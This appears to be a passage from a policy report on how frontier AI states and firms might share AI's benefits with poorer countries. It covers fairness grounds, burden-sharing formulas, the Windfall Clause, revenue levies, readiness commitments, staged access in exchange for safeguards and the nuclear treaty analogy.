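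People have a claim on a particular invention when it would meet their need. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe how the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business, while women and babies elsewhere died in difficult births. Volvo, by contrast, let any manufacturer use the three-point seat belt without paying royalties after one of its engineers invented it in 1959.

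But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that many ordinary uses of AI are not yet necessary to secure anyone's basic rights. A ministry short of nurses may do more good by hiring some than by buying a model. Need is therefore a strong reason to give poor countries money or let them choose the help they get, but it is a reason to give them AI only where AI works better than the alternatives, as it may for flood warnings.

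Many governments would reply that their first duty is to their own citizens. John Rawls, an American political philosopher, defended a limited duty to foreigners in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought well-off societies must help those that lack the means to run decent institutions, but only until they can run them. He imagined two equally rich societies, one of which industrialises and saves while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later, the first is twice as wealthy, but Rawls thought it unacceptable to tax it for the benefit of the second. By this reasoning, the United States might owe help to a country that cannot run a basic health service, but it would not owe Malaysia help merely because Malaysia has fewer chips.

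Pogge (1999), in *A Global Resources Dividend*, argues that rich countries' governments help to shape and enforce economic rules that keep many people poor, so they have a duty to stop contributing to harm as well as a duty to help. One such rule, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also criticise, lets whoever holds power in a country sell its natural resources. Pogge proposes a fund for the world's poor, into which governments would pay a small part of the value of the resources their countries use or sell. His argument depends on how much poverty these rules cause, which is hard to establish. It applies more directly to chip controls, because a government that forbids its firms to sell chips to a country does more than decline to help.

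A government can also put its own citizens first and still give something to foreigners. If the United States alone paid $1 billion a year into an AI fund, that would cost about $3 per resident.

### Gains, data and labour

Frontier firms and the states that host them gain far more from AI than most others do. These gains are a joint achievement, built on centuries of published science and on universities that taxpayers helped to fund. If those who profit from a joint achievement should give something back, frontier firms and states owe more than others. Developers can answer that they earned the gains, because they took the risks and did the work while others with the same published science did not. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, accept that this may entitle developers to a larger share and reject only the claim that developers may keep everything. They are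 right, but this leaves a very wide range of possible shares.

Another philosopher, Robert Nozick, doubted that people owe anything for benefits they merely receive. In his example, neighbours set up a loudspeaker system to broadcast music and stories, and take turns running it. He thought they could not force a resident who had enjoyed listening to give up a day to run it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI firms, unlike this resident, do more than receive a benefit, because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it.

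A narrower argument starts from particular contributions. Models depend on writing, images and recordings from many countries, on people who label data and on people who mine the metals for chips. People who help to make a valuable product should get part of its value, and many of these contributors have received little or nothing, so firms that pay them now are settling a debt rather than being generous. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes profit sharing partly as compensation for the human work behind AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij complain that talk of sharing "benefits" hides the extractive origins of the profits.

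This is hard to turn into a rule for helping poor countries. Miners and data workers were paid, even if poorly, and nobody can trace what each web page added to a model. If someone could, much of the money would probably go to Americans and Britons, because so much of the text online is in English. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that since nobody can measure the contributions, it is best to make sure everyone benefits. This is practical, but a farmer who has never put anything online would be receiving the money for some other reason, such as need.

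Claims by identifiable people are easier to settle. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, after downloading their books from pirate libraries. Only books registered with the US Copyright Office qualified, so many foreign authors got nothing. An international agreement could extend such payments across borders, but the money would be owed to the owners of the work and would not replace a fund for poor countries.

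### Risk and restraint

Anyone might suffer if a powerful model helped someone build a weapon or escaped its developer's control, but the developers and their investors collect most of the profit. Shue holds that parties who gain by imposing burdens on others without their consent should later carry extra burdens themselves, at least as large as the advantage they took. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, likewise object to a future in which a few firms make enormous profits after all of humanity has borne the risk.

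This argument is much weaker for AI than for climate change, because AI has no clear counterpart to past emissions. Scientists can estimate a country's emissions in tonnes, and they know that each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming. AI has no agreed total of harm to divide among countries. Its gravest dangers may never happen, and present harms such as fraud do not rise in step with a country's stock of chips, since a criminal can do a lot with a small downloaded model. Even with emissions, it is hard to assign particular damage. Caney cites a projection that the sea will rise by just under two metres in Bangladesh by 2100, of which only 70 centimetres would be due to human-caused climate change.

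Risk is also mainly a reason to make AI safer. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have a legal duty to assess AI's dangers and regulate it. A government could meet this duty without sharing any technology. If harm does occur, Caney's work on past polluters suggests a fair limit on what developers should pay. He argues that people who could not have known they were causing harm should still pay for it if they benefited, but no more than they gained. AI firms could set aside money for such claims, but that money would not be available for clinics in the meantime.

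Asking other countries for restraint gives frontier states a different reason to contribute. A country that agrees not to build dangerous systems, or lets inspectors into its data centres, takes on a burden for something that frontier states want. Shue thinks it unfair to expect people who lack necessities to help solve richer people's problems without getting help with their own. He compares it to asking a starving person to stop looking for food and help mend a leaking roof, with no promise of a meal. By this reasoning, states that ask for restraint should compensate the countries that accept it and offer them something they urgently need. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar exchange. Countries that accepted the safeguards of an international AI agency could import advanced chips, much as countries that renounce nuclear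 weapons can expect access to civilian nuclear technology.

The poorest countries, however, could not build a frontier model, so paying each country in proportion to what it gave up would send most of the money to countries such as India and the United Arab Emirates, which have more capacity to build one. A government might even start a project so that others would pay it to stop. Belfield's scheme avoids this by offering chips, but a country that refused the safeguards would lose chips it could otherwise have bought, so the offer is partly a threat. A more cautious rule would pay the actual cost of inspections and security, and distribute anything beyond that according to need.

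### The Greenhouse Development Rights formula

Different grounds can lead to different amounts, and negotiators need a single figure for each country. Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues, in *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework*, a 2008 report on climate policy, combine ability to pay with responsibility for emissions:

RCI = aC + bR

The Responsibility and Capacity Indicator (RCI) is a country's percentage share of the world's climate bill. C is the country's share of the world's capacity to pay, and R is its share of responsibility. The weights, a and b, add up to 1, and Baer and colleagues set both at 0.5.

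A country's capacity is the income its people have above a threshold of $7,500 each per year, adjusted for local prices. This threshold, about $20 a day, is 25% higher than the income at which malnutrition and high infant mortality start to become uncommon. A country's responsibility is its emissions since 1990, excluding those from consumption below the same threshold. About 70% of the world's people were below the threshold, and they had caused only about 15% of all emissions.

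The formula uses individual incomes, so it includes the income of a rich minority even in a country that is poor on average. For example, two countries of ten people could both have an average income of $7,000. In one, everyone earns $7,000, so the country's capacity is zero. In the other, nine people earn $3,000 each and one earns $43,000, so the country's capacity is $35,500.

By the report's figures for 2010, the United States had 29.7% of capacity and 36.4% of responsibility, so its share of the bill was about 33%. India had 17% of the world's people but a share of 0.5%. The shares change as countries grow, and the report projected that China's would rise from 5.5% in 2010 to about 15% in 2030. If the world had needed $1 trillion in 2020, the United States would have owed about $290 billion, China $100 billion and India $12 billion. Putting all countries on one scale would avoid the long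 disputes over the climate convention's lists of countries.

The results depend on settings that have no obviously correct value. Between two editions of their report, Baer and colleagues lowered the threshold from $9,000 to $7,500. SEI's *Climate Equity Reference Calculator*, an online tool from the same team, lets users choose the weights, the start date and how steeply the charge rises with income. The World Resources Institute's *Technical Note* describes a similar calculator for climate finance. Governments can therefore argue for whichever settings suit them. On the 2010 figures, the United States would pay $67 billion less of a $1 trillion bill if shares were based only on capacity rather than only on responsibility.

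An AI version could measure capacity in the same way. The most practical substitute for emissions is probably a country's share of frontier compute (the compute behind the most capable models). This shows who holds the technology, and so roughly who gains from it and who may be creating new risks, but not who has done harm. It is also imprecise, because a data centre in Virginia may be serving a hospital in Nairobi, and chips that train a new model may create more risk than chips that answer questions.

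### Dividing a billion dollars

Three invented states, A, B and C, have to provide $1 billion a year for an AI fund. A has 60% of their combined frontier compute and 45% of their combined income, B has 30% of each, and C has 10% of the compute and 25% of the income. Under the equal-weight rule, A's share is the average of 60% and 45%, or 52.5%.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Fairness ground |
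|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone | $450 million | $300 million | $250 million | Ability to pay |
| Compute alone | $600 million | $300 million | $100 million | Gain from AI, and risk imposed on others |
| Equal-weight average | $525 million | $300 million | $175 million | All three |
| Income above a threshold | $540 million | $340 million | $120 million | Ability to pay, with basic needs protected |

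Using the average instead of income alone moves $75 million from C's bill to A's. For every ten percentage points of weight that negotiators shift from income to compute, A pays $15 million more and C pays $15 million less. B pays $300 million under each of the first three rules, so it could be a useful mediator between A and C.

Dividing the bill by income alone charges all three states the same percentage of their income, which is the flat rate that Shue criticised. The last row corrects for this as Baer and colleagues do, by excluding income below the threshold. Suppose this excludes 10% of A's income, 15% of B's and 64% of C's, because C has many poor people. Then $75 of every $100 the three states earn together counts, with $40.50 from A, $25.50 from B and $9 from C. This cuts C's bill by more than half. Averaging these shares with the shares based on compute would give bills of $570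 million for A, $320 million for B and $110 million for C.

Suppose a fourth state joined that was as rich as B but had no frontier compute. If shares depended only on compute, it would pay nothing, which is hard to defend if the fund exists to meet basic needs. Under the equal-weight average, it would pay something, but less than B. Caney takes a similar position on climate change, arguing that all the wealthy should contribute but that those who grew rich unjustly should contribute more. Holding compute is not an injustice, though, so B's larger share would have to be justified by its gains from AI or the risks it creates.

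For an AI fund, the equal-weight average with an income threshold seems the most defensible of these rules, because it reflects more than one ground and protects poor people in the contributing states. But the choice of rule matters less than whether A takes part. If A refused to pay its $525 million, B and C would have to more than double their contributions to keep the fund at $1 billion.

### Which duties suit states and which suit firms

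Caney argues that climate duties fall on anyone who causes emissions or has wealth, including companies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe two views of who must act when people's basic rights go unmet. In the first, states are responsible first, and others with the means to help must act only when states fail. In the second, everyone, including firms, has direct duties but can choose how to carry them out. An agreement on AI can use both views, because the grounds for a duty apply to different parties.

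Ability to pay and basic need apply most naturally to states. A government can tax everyone who is well off, including people and companies that have nothing to do with AI, and voters can hold it to account for the spending. Governments that ask other countries for restraint should also pay for that restraint. Gains from AI and the use of other people's data are better reasons to charge AI firms, which have the profits and the data. Risk applies to both, since governments set the safety rules and firms should bear the cost of following them. Firms would also have to supply help that governments cannot, such as access to models and time with engineers.

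The duties of firms and states can overlap. AI profits raise a state's income, so charging both in full would count some of the same money twice. One solution is to deduct the firms' payments from the state's share. If A owes $525 million and a levy on its firms raises $200 million, its government pays the remaining $325 million. The fund gets the same total, and A's parliament decides how much comes from shareholders and how much from other taxpayers.

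A charge on firms needs a base. WHO's influenza scheme uses average sales, but most proposals for AI start from profits.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-known is the Windfall Clause, the advance promise to donate part of any enormous profits, which O'Keefe and colleagues designed to be legally binding. The obligation works like income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit, but the slices are percentages of world output, so they grow with the world economy. The paper gives the example of a firm that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion:

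| Slice of annual profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this slice | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The firm would give away slightly less than 10% of its profit. It would always keep at least half of each extra dollar, which largely answers the objection about incentives.

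A firm has the most reason to sign a windfall clause while its success is still unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose a firm has a 1% chance of reaching windfall profits and would then owe the same donation every year forever. Discounting future payments at 10% a year, they put the expected cost at about $650 million. They note that this is only about 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in cash in 2015, but this compares a permanent commitment with one year's giving. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines the idea with a mathematical model of firms racing to develop AI. If all the firms have signed, the winner's prize is smaller, so each firm should have less reason to neglect safety to win.

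O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, because elected governments would decide how to spend the money. But a firm can sign the clause without waiting for a parliament to pass a law, and the donations can cross borders, whereas most tax revenue stays in the country that collects it. They also worry that firms would find loopholes or use accounting tricks to reduce their reported profits.

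The clause does little for a health ministry that needs help now. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a firm would owe nothing until its annual profit passed 0.1% of that, or about $120 billion. With a profit of $200 billion, it would owe 1% of the $80 billion above that threshold, or $800 million. Nvidia's profit was roughly $120 billion in its financial year to January 2026, but companies that mainly develop models earn far less. Still, signing has become a more serious commitment since 2019. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, which suggests that they no longer consider huge profits a remote possibility.

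### Revenue or profit

Basing a levy on revenue rather than profit can decide whether a firm pays anything. Suppose an AI developer has revenue of $17 billion in one quarter but makes an operating loss of $567 million. A 1% levy on revenue would raise $170 million, while a levy on operating profit would raise nothing, however high the rate. If revenue stayed at that level for a year, the 1% levy would raise $680 million from this one company, more than two-thirds of the hypothetical billion-dollar fund.

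An AI company's revenue and profit can change quickly. Fortune (2026), citing investor documents, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to more than $11.5 billion in the second, when its adjusted operating income was positive. A 1% levy on revenue would have raised $47 million in the first quarter and more than $115 million in the second. A levy on profit would have raised something in the second quarter, but the amount would have depended on which costs the company could leave out. For 2025, a levy on net profit would have raised nothing, because The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the company made a loss. A fund that relied on profits could not plan a year ahead, and an AI firm can keep its profits low for years by spending heavily on chips.

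Profit is still the better measure of what a firm has gained and can afford. A 1% levy on revenue takes half the profit of a firm with a 2% profit margin, but only a fortieth of the profit of a firm with a 40% margin. Firms may also pass the levy on to customers, including the health ministries it is meant to help. A revenue levy can also tax the same money twice, first when a customer pays a model developer and again when the developer pays a cloud company to run the model.

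A firm with an operating loss may still be able to pay. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, and $170 million is about 0.26% of that. A workable rule might charge the greater of 0.5% of revenue and 5% of operating profit. The developer in the example would pay $85 million for its loss-making quarter, and would pay more than 0.5% of revenue once its operating profit exceeded 10% of revenue. Sales in low-income countries could be exempt, and cloud companies could deduct revenue they received from developers that had already paid the charge.

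A firm short of cash could pay in shares instead. At May's valuation, 0.1% of Anthropic was worth $965 million, nearly enough to finance the hypothetical fund for a year. The shares would give the fund part of any later windfall without a separate clause. But they could lose most of their value, so a fund that clinics relied on would need to sell some early.

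## What recipient states could promise: readiness and safeguards

A well-financed fund could still buy a country chips that go unused. Donors will want to know that the recipient can use what they pay for, and frontier states will want to know that nobody will steal or misuse it. A recipient state could make promises on both points, but it may need money, or the technology itself, before it can keep some of them.

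### Why buying technology is not enough

The idea of absorptive capacity comes from research on companies. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

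A firm gains much of its capacity to absorb new knowledge as a by-product of doing its own research or manufacturing. It can also hire consultants, but Cohen and Levinthal think this works less well when the new knowledge has to fit into the rest of the firm's work, because outsiders don't know its needs and routines. One expert isn't enough either, since colleagues need some background to understand what the expert tells them. A health ministry that pays a foreign company to set up a model for its clinics may get a working system that nobody in the ministry can correct when it gives bad advice in a local language.

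Existing capacity also makes it easier to build more. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field becomes worse at judging which developments matter, and catching up gets more expensive. Cohen and Levinthal call the extreme case "lockout". If countries work the same way, frontier states that withhold AI until a country is ready may keep it from becoming ready. However, Cohen and Levinthal's test found that American companies' research spending responded to how much there was to learn and how hard it was to learn, which is not direct evidence about countries.

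### Measuring a country's readiness

To benefit from AI, a country needs infrastructure and institutions as well as knowledgeable staff. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) lists affordable electricity, reliable internet, devices and basic skills as prerequisites. The Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) adds compute and locally relevant data. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, also count institutions, such as data protection laws and regional bodies. In a rural clinic, for example, a nurse must be able to charge a tablet, get online and read the model's answers. Someone must have tested the model on the way local patients speak, and an official must be responsible if the model harms a patient.

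Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and only 5% of those data centres are fit for AI, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. About 900 million people there are offline. The Bank still thinks that technology is no longer the main obstacle, and that most developing countries will gain more from adapting small, cheap models than from building large ones.

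Weak institutions can also cancel a natural advantage such as cheap electricity. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models trade in computing power among 85 countries. Because they all pay roughly the same for chips, production costs differ by only 12 to 20%, even between countries with cheap and expensive electricity. Buyers' doubts about a country's contracts, regulation or data protection can easily outweigh that difference.

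The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index* combines many of these conditions into one score. It covers 174 countries as of 2023 and draws on official data and opinion surveys. Its four areas are digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, advanced economies average 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32, as Vota (2026) reports in *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence*.

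If donors used the index as an entry test, a pass mark of 0.5 would exclude the average emerging market as well as nearly every poor country. A fairer comparison allows for a country's starting point. One study, which the World Bank describes, compared each country's score with what its economic complexity (the variety and sophistication of what it exports) would predict. Rwanda was the only low-income country that stood out for scoring above its prediction. It has privacy laws that match international standards and an office for responsible AI, so a poor country can evidently improve its institutions long before it can afford many data centres.

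The index describes conditions for using AI, but cannot show whether countries with better scores gain more. The best-known evidence on imported technology in general comes from *How Does Foreign Direct Investment Affect Economic Growth?* (Borensztein, De Gregorio and Lee, 1998). It examines investment from industrial countries in 69 developing countries over two decades, assuming that foreign companies bring technology with them. Foreign investment raised growth more than domestic investment did, but only in countries above a minimum level of schooling. Carkovic and Levine later used different statistical methods and found no reliable effect on growth, even after allowing for education. A threshold is plausible, but this evidence is too weak to justify setting it at any particular level.

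A trial in Kenya is closer to the clinics' situation. Otis and colleagues gave some small business owners an AI adviser through WhatsApp, and it made no clear difference on average. Owners who were already doing well did better with it, while those who were struggling did worse. Giving everyone the same access can therefore widen gaps and even do harm, which is a reason to pay for training and support too.

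### Promises that someone can check

A government that promises to "build AI readiness" has promised almost nothing. The health ministry's government could make narrower promises:

| Promise | How an outsider could check it | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|
| A named regulator for AI in clinics | The law that gives it powers, and its published decisions | Little |
| Rules on patient records | The rules, and a sample of clinics that follow them | Little |
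| Trained staff | A practical test, and the number still in post after two years | Trainers, and perhaps part of the salaries |
| Power and internet in clinics | Meter readings and measured connection speeds | Most of the initial cost |
| Local-language test data | Recordings that patients agreed to, with a description of how the ministry collected them | Part of the cost |
| A maintenance budget | A separate line in the health budget, and accounts of the spending | A share that falls each year |

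The wording of a training promise affects what governments do. If donors count everyone who completes a course, a ministry can meet its target with two-day workshops. Cohen and Levinthal's work suggests that brief exposure achieves little, and trained engineers often leave. If donors count the trained people still in their jobs after two years, the government has a reason to pay them properly and give them useful work.

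Donors can fairly ask for a regulator and privacy rules at the start, because these depend mainly on political decisions. Electricity, internet connections and most training depend on money that the poorest governments do not have. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* points out that high public debt leaves little room for expensive AI policies. If donors insisted on a reliable electricity supply before giving anything, they would exclude many of the countries that most need help.

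The two sides' promises could instead run in parallel. Donors might agree to pay for solar panels by March, and the government to keep them working from September. If the money arrived six months late, the government's deadline would also move back six months. The ozone treaty similarly lets poorer countries cite inadequate help when they can't meet their obligations. For maintenance, donors could pay 80% in the first year and 20 percentage points less each year after that, so the government would pay everything from the fifth year. If a government is unwilling to pay even 20% in the first year, it may not want the system very much.

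### Proposals to exchange access for safety

Readiness mostly benefits the recipient. Safeguards also protect other countries, so several proposals offer access in return for them.

Oxford's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution of AI's economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading in one package. It also sets out prerequisites for readiness among "Global Majority" states, broadly the developing countries. Wiaterek and Snoeij, who both contributed to the framework, had earlier identified the recipients' obstacles as gaps in education, infrastructure, technical ability and regulation, a list much like the World Bank's.

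The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) describes some proposals from a workshop that contributed to the framework. India could use its public supercomputers to provide computing credits, host multilingual models and train other governments' staff. Experts from developing countries would also lead a review of AI's benefits and harms after people start using it. Harms such as biometric surveillance are poorly documented in these countries. The review could let recipients help decide which dangers the safeguards should address, rather than simply promise to prevent the ones that worry frontier states.

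In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies but open to most states that accept its terms. Members would regulate their most advanced AI systems to common safety standards. Members that gain most from AI would have to share the benefits, and recipients would take the lead in saying what they wanted, such as cheap access, help with adapting models or cash. Members would work together to keep high-risk systems from non-members. A state that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and software.

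O'Keefe worries most that a recipient might leave the club and keep the chips and model weights. Sharing must therefore be generous enough to attract states but "robust to their defection". He also concedes that China might offer technology with fewer conditions, and that the club would be much weaker if China made its own advanced chips and stayed outside. China's published models already give recipients an alternative to membership, at least for ordinary uses.

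*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026), published by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva in July 2026, proposes a less demanding version. Binding rules would cover only extreme dangers, such as loss of control over AI or its use to make biological weapons. They would apply only to systems that are trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations or more and are far more capable than earlier ones. Most other rules would stay national. In return, countries would get shared regional computing centres, public funding for open models and help adapting those models.

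Few recipient states train models near that threshold, so most would give up little under Stauffacher's plan. But they would also support rules that protect them. His plan relies less than O'Keefe's on the threat of exclusion, since nobody can take back an open model. That makes the benefits more dependable for recipients, but it also makes their safety promises harder to enforce with penalties.

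### The nuclear bargain and its record

Both proposals and Belfield's agreement on chips draw on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, Article IV confirmed their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The nuclear powers that joined also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

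More states have refrained from building nuclear weapons than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because military alliances and the cost of the weapons also discouraged governments.

The sharing half has a weaker reputation. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, and the agency helps many more with cancer treatment, farming and water. But members must help pay for inspections through its regular budget, while its technical help relies mainly on a voluntary fund. Stauffacher writes that people in the Global South widely believe the promise has not been fully kept, and O'Keefe reports a similar complaint about the agency's programmes. For AI, Stauffacher wants access to be "real, funded, and early".

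Suppliers also changed the terms without the recipients' agreement. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, a group of exporting states began setting common conditions for nuclear sales. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had never joined the treaty, from one of its main conditions. India could then buy nuclear technology without giving up its weapons, although other countries had renounced nuclear weapons partly to get such trade. An AI agreement would lose support in the same way if a rich or strategically useful country could get chips without making the promises required of everyone else.

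North Korea's history is closer to what O'Keefe fears. It joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Political scientists disagree about how typical this is. Fuhrmann argued in 2009 that peaceful nuclear help makes countries more likely to start weapons programmes. Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons, partly because they attract scrutiny and make sanctions more costly.

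AI would be harder to inspect than uranium, which inspectors can measure, because copies of a model's weights are hard to find. As O'Keefe notes, AI chips also have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Wrongly refusing a country access would therefore do more damage, since it could deprive clinics, schools and businesses at once.

### Four steps of access

An agreement does not have to treat access as all or nothing. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, argue that AI's benefits and risks depend heavily on what kind of access people get, and that the effects of each kind are still poorly understood. This is a reason to begin with kinds that a supplier can withdraw if something goes wrong:

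| Step | Readiness | Safeguards | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote use of a model | Power, internet, trained users, local-language tests | Privacy rules, user accounts, records of use, blocks on dangerous requests | Yes, almost immediately |
| Hosted compute, meaning reserved chips in someone else's data centre | A few engineers, usable data, a running budget | Known users, activity records, limits on large training runs | Yes, but the country can keep its data and any weights it has copied |
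| Chips on site | Stable power, cooling, repair staff, a maintenance budget | Guards, regular chip counts, a ban on resale, inspections | Partly, by ending repairs, software updates and new deliveries |
| Copies of secret weights | A very secure data centre, security specialists, staff who can test the model | Strict limits on access and copying, outside security tests, prompt reports of theft | No, since a hidden copy may remain |

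Published weights fall outside these steps, because nobody can recall them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes that developers open models in stages as they demonstrate safety, but the developer makes that decision.

Kesira is an invented country of 12 million people. Its health ministry runs 400 rural clinics, 150 of them without reliable power. Kesira starts with remote use of a foreign model, after naming a regulator and adopting rules on patient records. If each clinic uses the model for 60 patients a day, 300 days a year, at one cent per use, the annual bill is $72,000. Satellite internet at $600 per clinic costs $240,000 a year, and solar panels for the 150 clinics cost $450,000 once. Donors pay for the panels and most of the internet. Tests show that the model works badly in one of Kesira's four languages, so the regulator keeps it out of the clinics that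 use that language.

The supplier could end the service in an afternoon. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), by the T7, a group of think tanks that advises the G7, recommends binding access rights and clauses that guarantee continuity. Kesira's contract therefore requires the supplier to give a year's notice before ending the service. After serious misuse, the supplier can end it without that notice but must keep basic services running for 60 days. The ministry also keeps paper forms and a small downloaded model as backups.

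By the third year, five engineers have learned enough from running the service to adapt a published model to the missing language. They reserve 16 chips in a regional data centre and use recordings that patients agreed to provide. The host can end the lease, but Kesira keeps the recordings and the adapted weights and can move them to another host. Its contract bans exit fees, in line with Cai and Guan's advice to include clauses against lock-in. Kesira also stores copies in a second country. Stauffacher reports that strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the fighting.

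In the fifth year, Kesira considers having its own chips. At $30,000 each, 64 chips would cost $1.92 million. If each needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, power would cost $168,000 a year. Each year, repairs might add $192,000 and six engineers together $150,000. Over five years, these running costs would come to $2.55 million, which is more than the price of the chips.

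Kesira instead agrees to build one site with three neighbours and share it equally. Its quarter of the purchase and running costs comes to about $224,000 a year. Renting 16 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $280,000 a year if they ran constantly, so the shared site saves money only if Kesira keeps its chips busy more than about four-fifths of the time. The four governments promise to count the chips twice a year, not to resell them and to admit inspectors. If one broke these promises, the supplier could refuse spare parts, but the chips would keep working for some time.

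The last step is to receive a copy of a secret model's weights. Kesira would need a much more secure building and specialists whom its banks and army also want to hire. A published model is good enough for its clinics, so it decides not to apply. Another country might want secret weights so that no supplier could cut off an essential service. As an intermediate arrangement, the developer could run the model on protected machines inside that country. The country would keep its data at home but still depend on the developer.

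O'Keefe wants suppliers to be able to withdraw what they share, while T7 wants recipients to be able to rely on it. Some technical ideas make this conflict worse. O'Keefe mentions chips that could block certain uses after export. A supplier with that power might be willing to sell more chips, but a hospital using them would have to trust that the supplier would never block its work during a trade dispute. An agreement could narrow the conflict by listing the few permitted reasons for withdrawal and requiring notice except in emergencies.

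### When conditions become gatekeeping

Even sensible conditions can become a way to keep other countries behind. Frontier states would probably write the conditions, judge who meets them and gain commercially from a rival's delay. Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that sharing may mirror existing dependence and serve American or Chinese influence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, combines security with competitive aims when it recommends data centres in the Gulf with both "security measures" and safeguards to stop the Gulf states from overtaking the American lead in compute.

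Removing all conditions would not necessarily help recipients. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that developers may be unwilling to export to countries with unsuitable or inconsistent rules. A country can address that concern by meeting a clear standard, provided the standard does not change each time the country applies.

The agreement should therefore publish its criteria and tie each one to a particular need or danger. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency created in 2004, offers a partial model. It used public scorecards to help choose countries. The scorecards used outside data and mostly compared each country with others of similar income. The agency also offered smaller programmes to some countries that had not yet qualified. Politics still affected the final choice, but everyone could see when a country with good scores was not chosen.

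Deadlines matter because a supplier can refuse a country by never replying. A 1995 American order gives officials 90 days to settle an export licence application, but it lets them pause that period for several reasons. An AI agreement could allow automatic approval of remote use if nobody objected within 30 days. Automatic approval would be reckless for chips or secret model weights, so a supplier that misses the deadline in those cases should have to give written reasons, and the case should go to an appeal panel.

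The panel would need members from recipient states and nobody from the government or company that made the decision. It could order a new decision when officials had ignored the criteria or relied on wrong facts. A frontier state would not show secret intelligence to every applicant, but one panel member with security clearance could read it and tell the others whether it supported the refusal. The applicant would still have to answer an accusation it could not fully see.

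Recipients should also get help to fix faults before assessors decide whether to refuse them. Suppose assessors visit Kesira's shared site and find that it has no night guards and only one person who can repair the cooling system. In a pass-or-fail system, the four countries would lose a year and perhaps their financing. The assessors could instead list the two faults, release money to correct them and return six months later, while the clinics kept using rented chips. If the site still had no guards by then, despite money for their wages, a refusal would be fair.

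## Why sharing duties are hard to enforce

A supplier that believes Kesira has broken its promises can stop supplying it. Kesira can do much less if the supplier breaks its own. An agreement could fail in three ways, and in each case different people would notice and different people could respond:

| Failure | Who could detect it | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier state does not deliver, for example by paying half its share | The fund's accountants, at once | Criticism, loss of votes, perhaps lost sales in other countries |
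| A firm does not cooperate, for example by supplying an outdated model | The clinics, though only the firm knows what else it could have supplied | A lawsuit if there is a contract, or an order from its home government |
| A recipient breaks its safeguards, for example by letting an undisclosed company use its chips | Inspectors, the supplier or foreign intelligence services | Loss of repairs, new deliveries or the whole service |

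The body that detects a breach often cannot punish it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements and finds that in the nuclear one, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects but has to refer serious breaches to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The United States and China, the two frontier AI states, can each veto a Security Council resolution, so this route would not work against either of them.

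People other than inspectors sometimes uncover breaches of international agreements. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty that has no inspections. Employees may likewise be the first to know that an AI firm is withholding promised capacity, so legal protection for those who report it would be useful.

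### When a treaty holds without a world authority

The economist Scott Barrett (1994) stresses that no third party can enforce an international environmental agreement, so it has to be self-enforcing. This means each member must do better by staying in and complying than by leaving or cheating.

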